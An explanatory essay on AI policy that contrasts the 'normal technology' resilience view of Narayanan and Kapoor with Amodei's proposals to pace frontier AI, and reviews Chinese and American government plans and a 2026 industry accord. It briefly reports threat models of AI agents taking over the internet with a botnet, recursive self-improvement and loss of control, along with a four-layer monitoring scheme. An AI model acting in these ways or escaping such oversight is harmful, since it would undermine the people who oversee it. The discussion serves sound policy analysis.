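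Three cases can't isolate the effect of skills. The United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant raw materials, and Japan's economy slowed after a property and share-price bubble burst. For AI, the argument also depends on people supplying the skills. If AI agents could adapt to each trade, a country with many data centres and few engineers might do well.

### Resilience and the price of restriction

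Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help AI spread by paying for what it needs to be useful, such as training, digitised public records and a reliable electricity supply. They don't think regulation necessarily slows this down. An American law of 2000, for example, helped online commerce by giving electronic signatures legal force.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also make reducing uncertainty a top policy goal. Governments would fund research on risks, study how people use AI, and require companies to report incidents. To guard against catastrophes, the essay recommends *resilience*, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. The main alternative is *nonproliferation*, which restricts who may build or obtain the most capable models.

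Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting who may offer capable models concentrates power. If only a few companies may offer them, those companies face less competition, and thousands of products depend on the same few models and share their faults. Defenders outside those companies lose access to the best tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their own proposals, such as openly released models and a variety of regulators, would spread power if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

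In May 2026 they returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to Derek Thompson. They treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree, with three marks:

- The government acts on harms it anticipates, not harms that have occurred, especially when less restrictive measures are available.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
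- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention and export controls on chips a modest one. They object most to licensing that would let a government decide which models anyone may release, and think nonproliferation would lead to it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are well known. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, so a government that wanted a capability to stay scarce would have to keep adding restrictions.

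Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is computer security. Programmers have long used *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see which ones break it. Anyone can download these tools, which find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in the internet's early years 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

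They also make clear that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company to cause harm. Safety depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how quickly defenders respond.

Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in hospital software, and hospitals need nine months to install the repair. If the developer shares the flaw with defenders but withholds the model, and downloadable models gain the same ability four months later, hospitals are exposed for five months instead of nine. If hospitals could install the repair in three months, the same delay would protect them completely. Restriction and resilience therefore work best together, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept short delays that give defenders time to prepare.

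The weakness of the plan in "AI as Normal Technology" is that it needs many competent public bodies to cooperate. The paper acknowledges that the American federal government is bad at this, which is one reason a single order to a few companies looks attractive. It favors repairing ordinary policymaking, but attacks could come before the repair is finished.

### The case for acting before deployment

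Thompson accepts the normal-technology thesis about jobs but not about safety, because developers do not know in advance everything a new model will be able to do. Defenders cannot prepare for a capability that nobody has noticed. If the capability itself is dangerous, a government that waits for evidence of harm may get that evidence too late. Rules about how customers use AI also do not cover accidents inside the laboratory, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

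That attack was one of two reasons Amodei (2026) gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, for slowing the improvement of AI models. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, if more capable, could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

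1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access its employees have, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify compliance.

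Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to study current models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. It proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

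Amodei's extra year or two is much longer than the few months that Narayanan and Kapoor think restriction can buy. They are estimating how quickly others catch up with a leading company that keeps advancing, whereas Amodei wants the leading companies to slow down together. His plan would therefore fail if one capable rival refused. To prevent this, he wants tighter controls on chips and on copying models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to grow in this way. China's Global Times called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

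Amodei's speed limits have the first mark of extraordinary intervention, because they would apply before any harm occurs. They lack the third, because he wants legislatures to enact them. The second mark fits misuse but fits loss of control poorly, because in that case the developer's own system would do the damage.

Amodei has a commercial interest in rules that his company, Anthropic, already follows, though slower progress would also cost it money. Some critics find his proposals too weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company speeds up the race by competing in it.

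Both sides also cite the slowness of institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to delay AI's effects. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello, and concludes that government may not react in time.

### What governments have written

China's State Council published its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative in August 2025. They cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and set a target for smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The initiative treats AI as a general-purpose technology, and its supporting measures, such as training, data, computing power and open-source software, follow from that view, but its timetable does not. Officials can get products into use within two years, but the history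 of electrification suggests that redesigning work around them takes much longer, and a penetration rate would not measure that redesign.

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 combines two framings. Its title, *Winning the Race*, and much of its introduction present AI as a contest for global dominance, and its plans to remove regulations, build data centres and control chip exports follow from this. But the plan also says that slow adoption in large organisations is holding back AI's benefits, so it proposes training for workers and places where firms can try out AI under relaxed rules, which is close to Ding's advice. It supports open models, testing advanced models for security risks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening is also one of Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures and is useful whether or not the country wins any race.

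In September 2026 the American government adopted the vocabulary of the superintelligence view. President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, an order that requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" wherever the law allows.

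Until someone drafts a new definition, "super intelligence" in Trump's order covers exactly what the law already called artificial intelligence, so even a spam filter could count. The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order justifies the new term by citing tools that "amplify human ingenuity", not systems that escape control. Hindustan Times reported that the change was meant to improve AI's public image, at a time when 71% of people in one poll wanted stricter guardrails.

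On the same day Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
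4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

This arrangement closely resembles the way large companies check their accounts, so it suits an ordinary technology with serious risks. It also reaches inside the laboratory, which meets part of Amodei's concern. But financial audits work partly because the law requires them and penalises false accounts. The accord is voluntary, appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, though its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

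Taken literally, the new name would call for much stronger measures, since a government that believed companies were building minds far beyond human ability would be unlikely to make checks voluntary. The measures are better explained by the wish to win a race and by the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this preference that day.

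### The cost of being wrong

Restrictions cost something whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. Write C for that cost, L for the loss if AI is dangerous and nobody restrains it, *p* for the chance that it is dangerous, and *e* for the share of the loss that restrictions would prevent. Restrictions are worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × L > C

Suppose the loss would be 100 times the cost of the restrictions.

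| Share of the loss that restrictions prevent | Worthwhile if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |

A small chance of disaster therefore justifies strict rules only if the rules work. People who fear superintelligence mostly argue about the probability of disaster (*p*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Narayanan and Kapoor's point about downloadable models implies that the rules would be less effective (a lower *e*), and their warning about concentrated power implies that the rules would do more harm (a higher *C*). If restrictions left defenders worse equipped than attackers, *e* could even be negative.

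In July 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. Their argument applies equally to confidently low estimates. *Radical Optionality* points out that governments facing such uncertainty are tempted to wait, and that waiting has its own risks. Low-cost measures, such as independent audits and the other policies both camps accept, are worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

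If governments treat AI as a normal technology and it is not, they may spend the critical years on training schemes and fixing software while laboratories automate their own research. Some of the governments' work would still help, since a well-defended hospital is harder to attack whoever the attacker is. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, and a government that lost control of AI might never get the chance to correct its policy.

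If governments treat AI as uncontrollable and it turns out to be a normal technology, a few licensed companies may gain lasting power, and officials preoccupied with catastrophe may neglect inequality and other ordinary harms. Patients would also wait longer for treatments. Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later.

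Governments can sometimes undo this second mistake. The United States once restricted encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, but court rulings and executive decisions later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But governments do not always give up such powers. Narayanan and Kapoor trace part of the growth of FBI surveillance to the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite.
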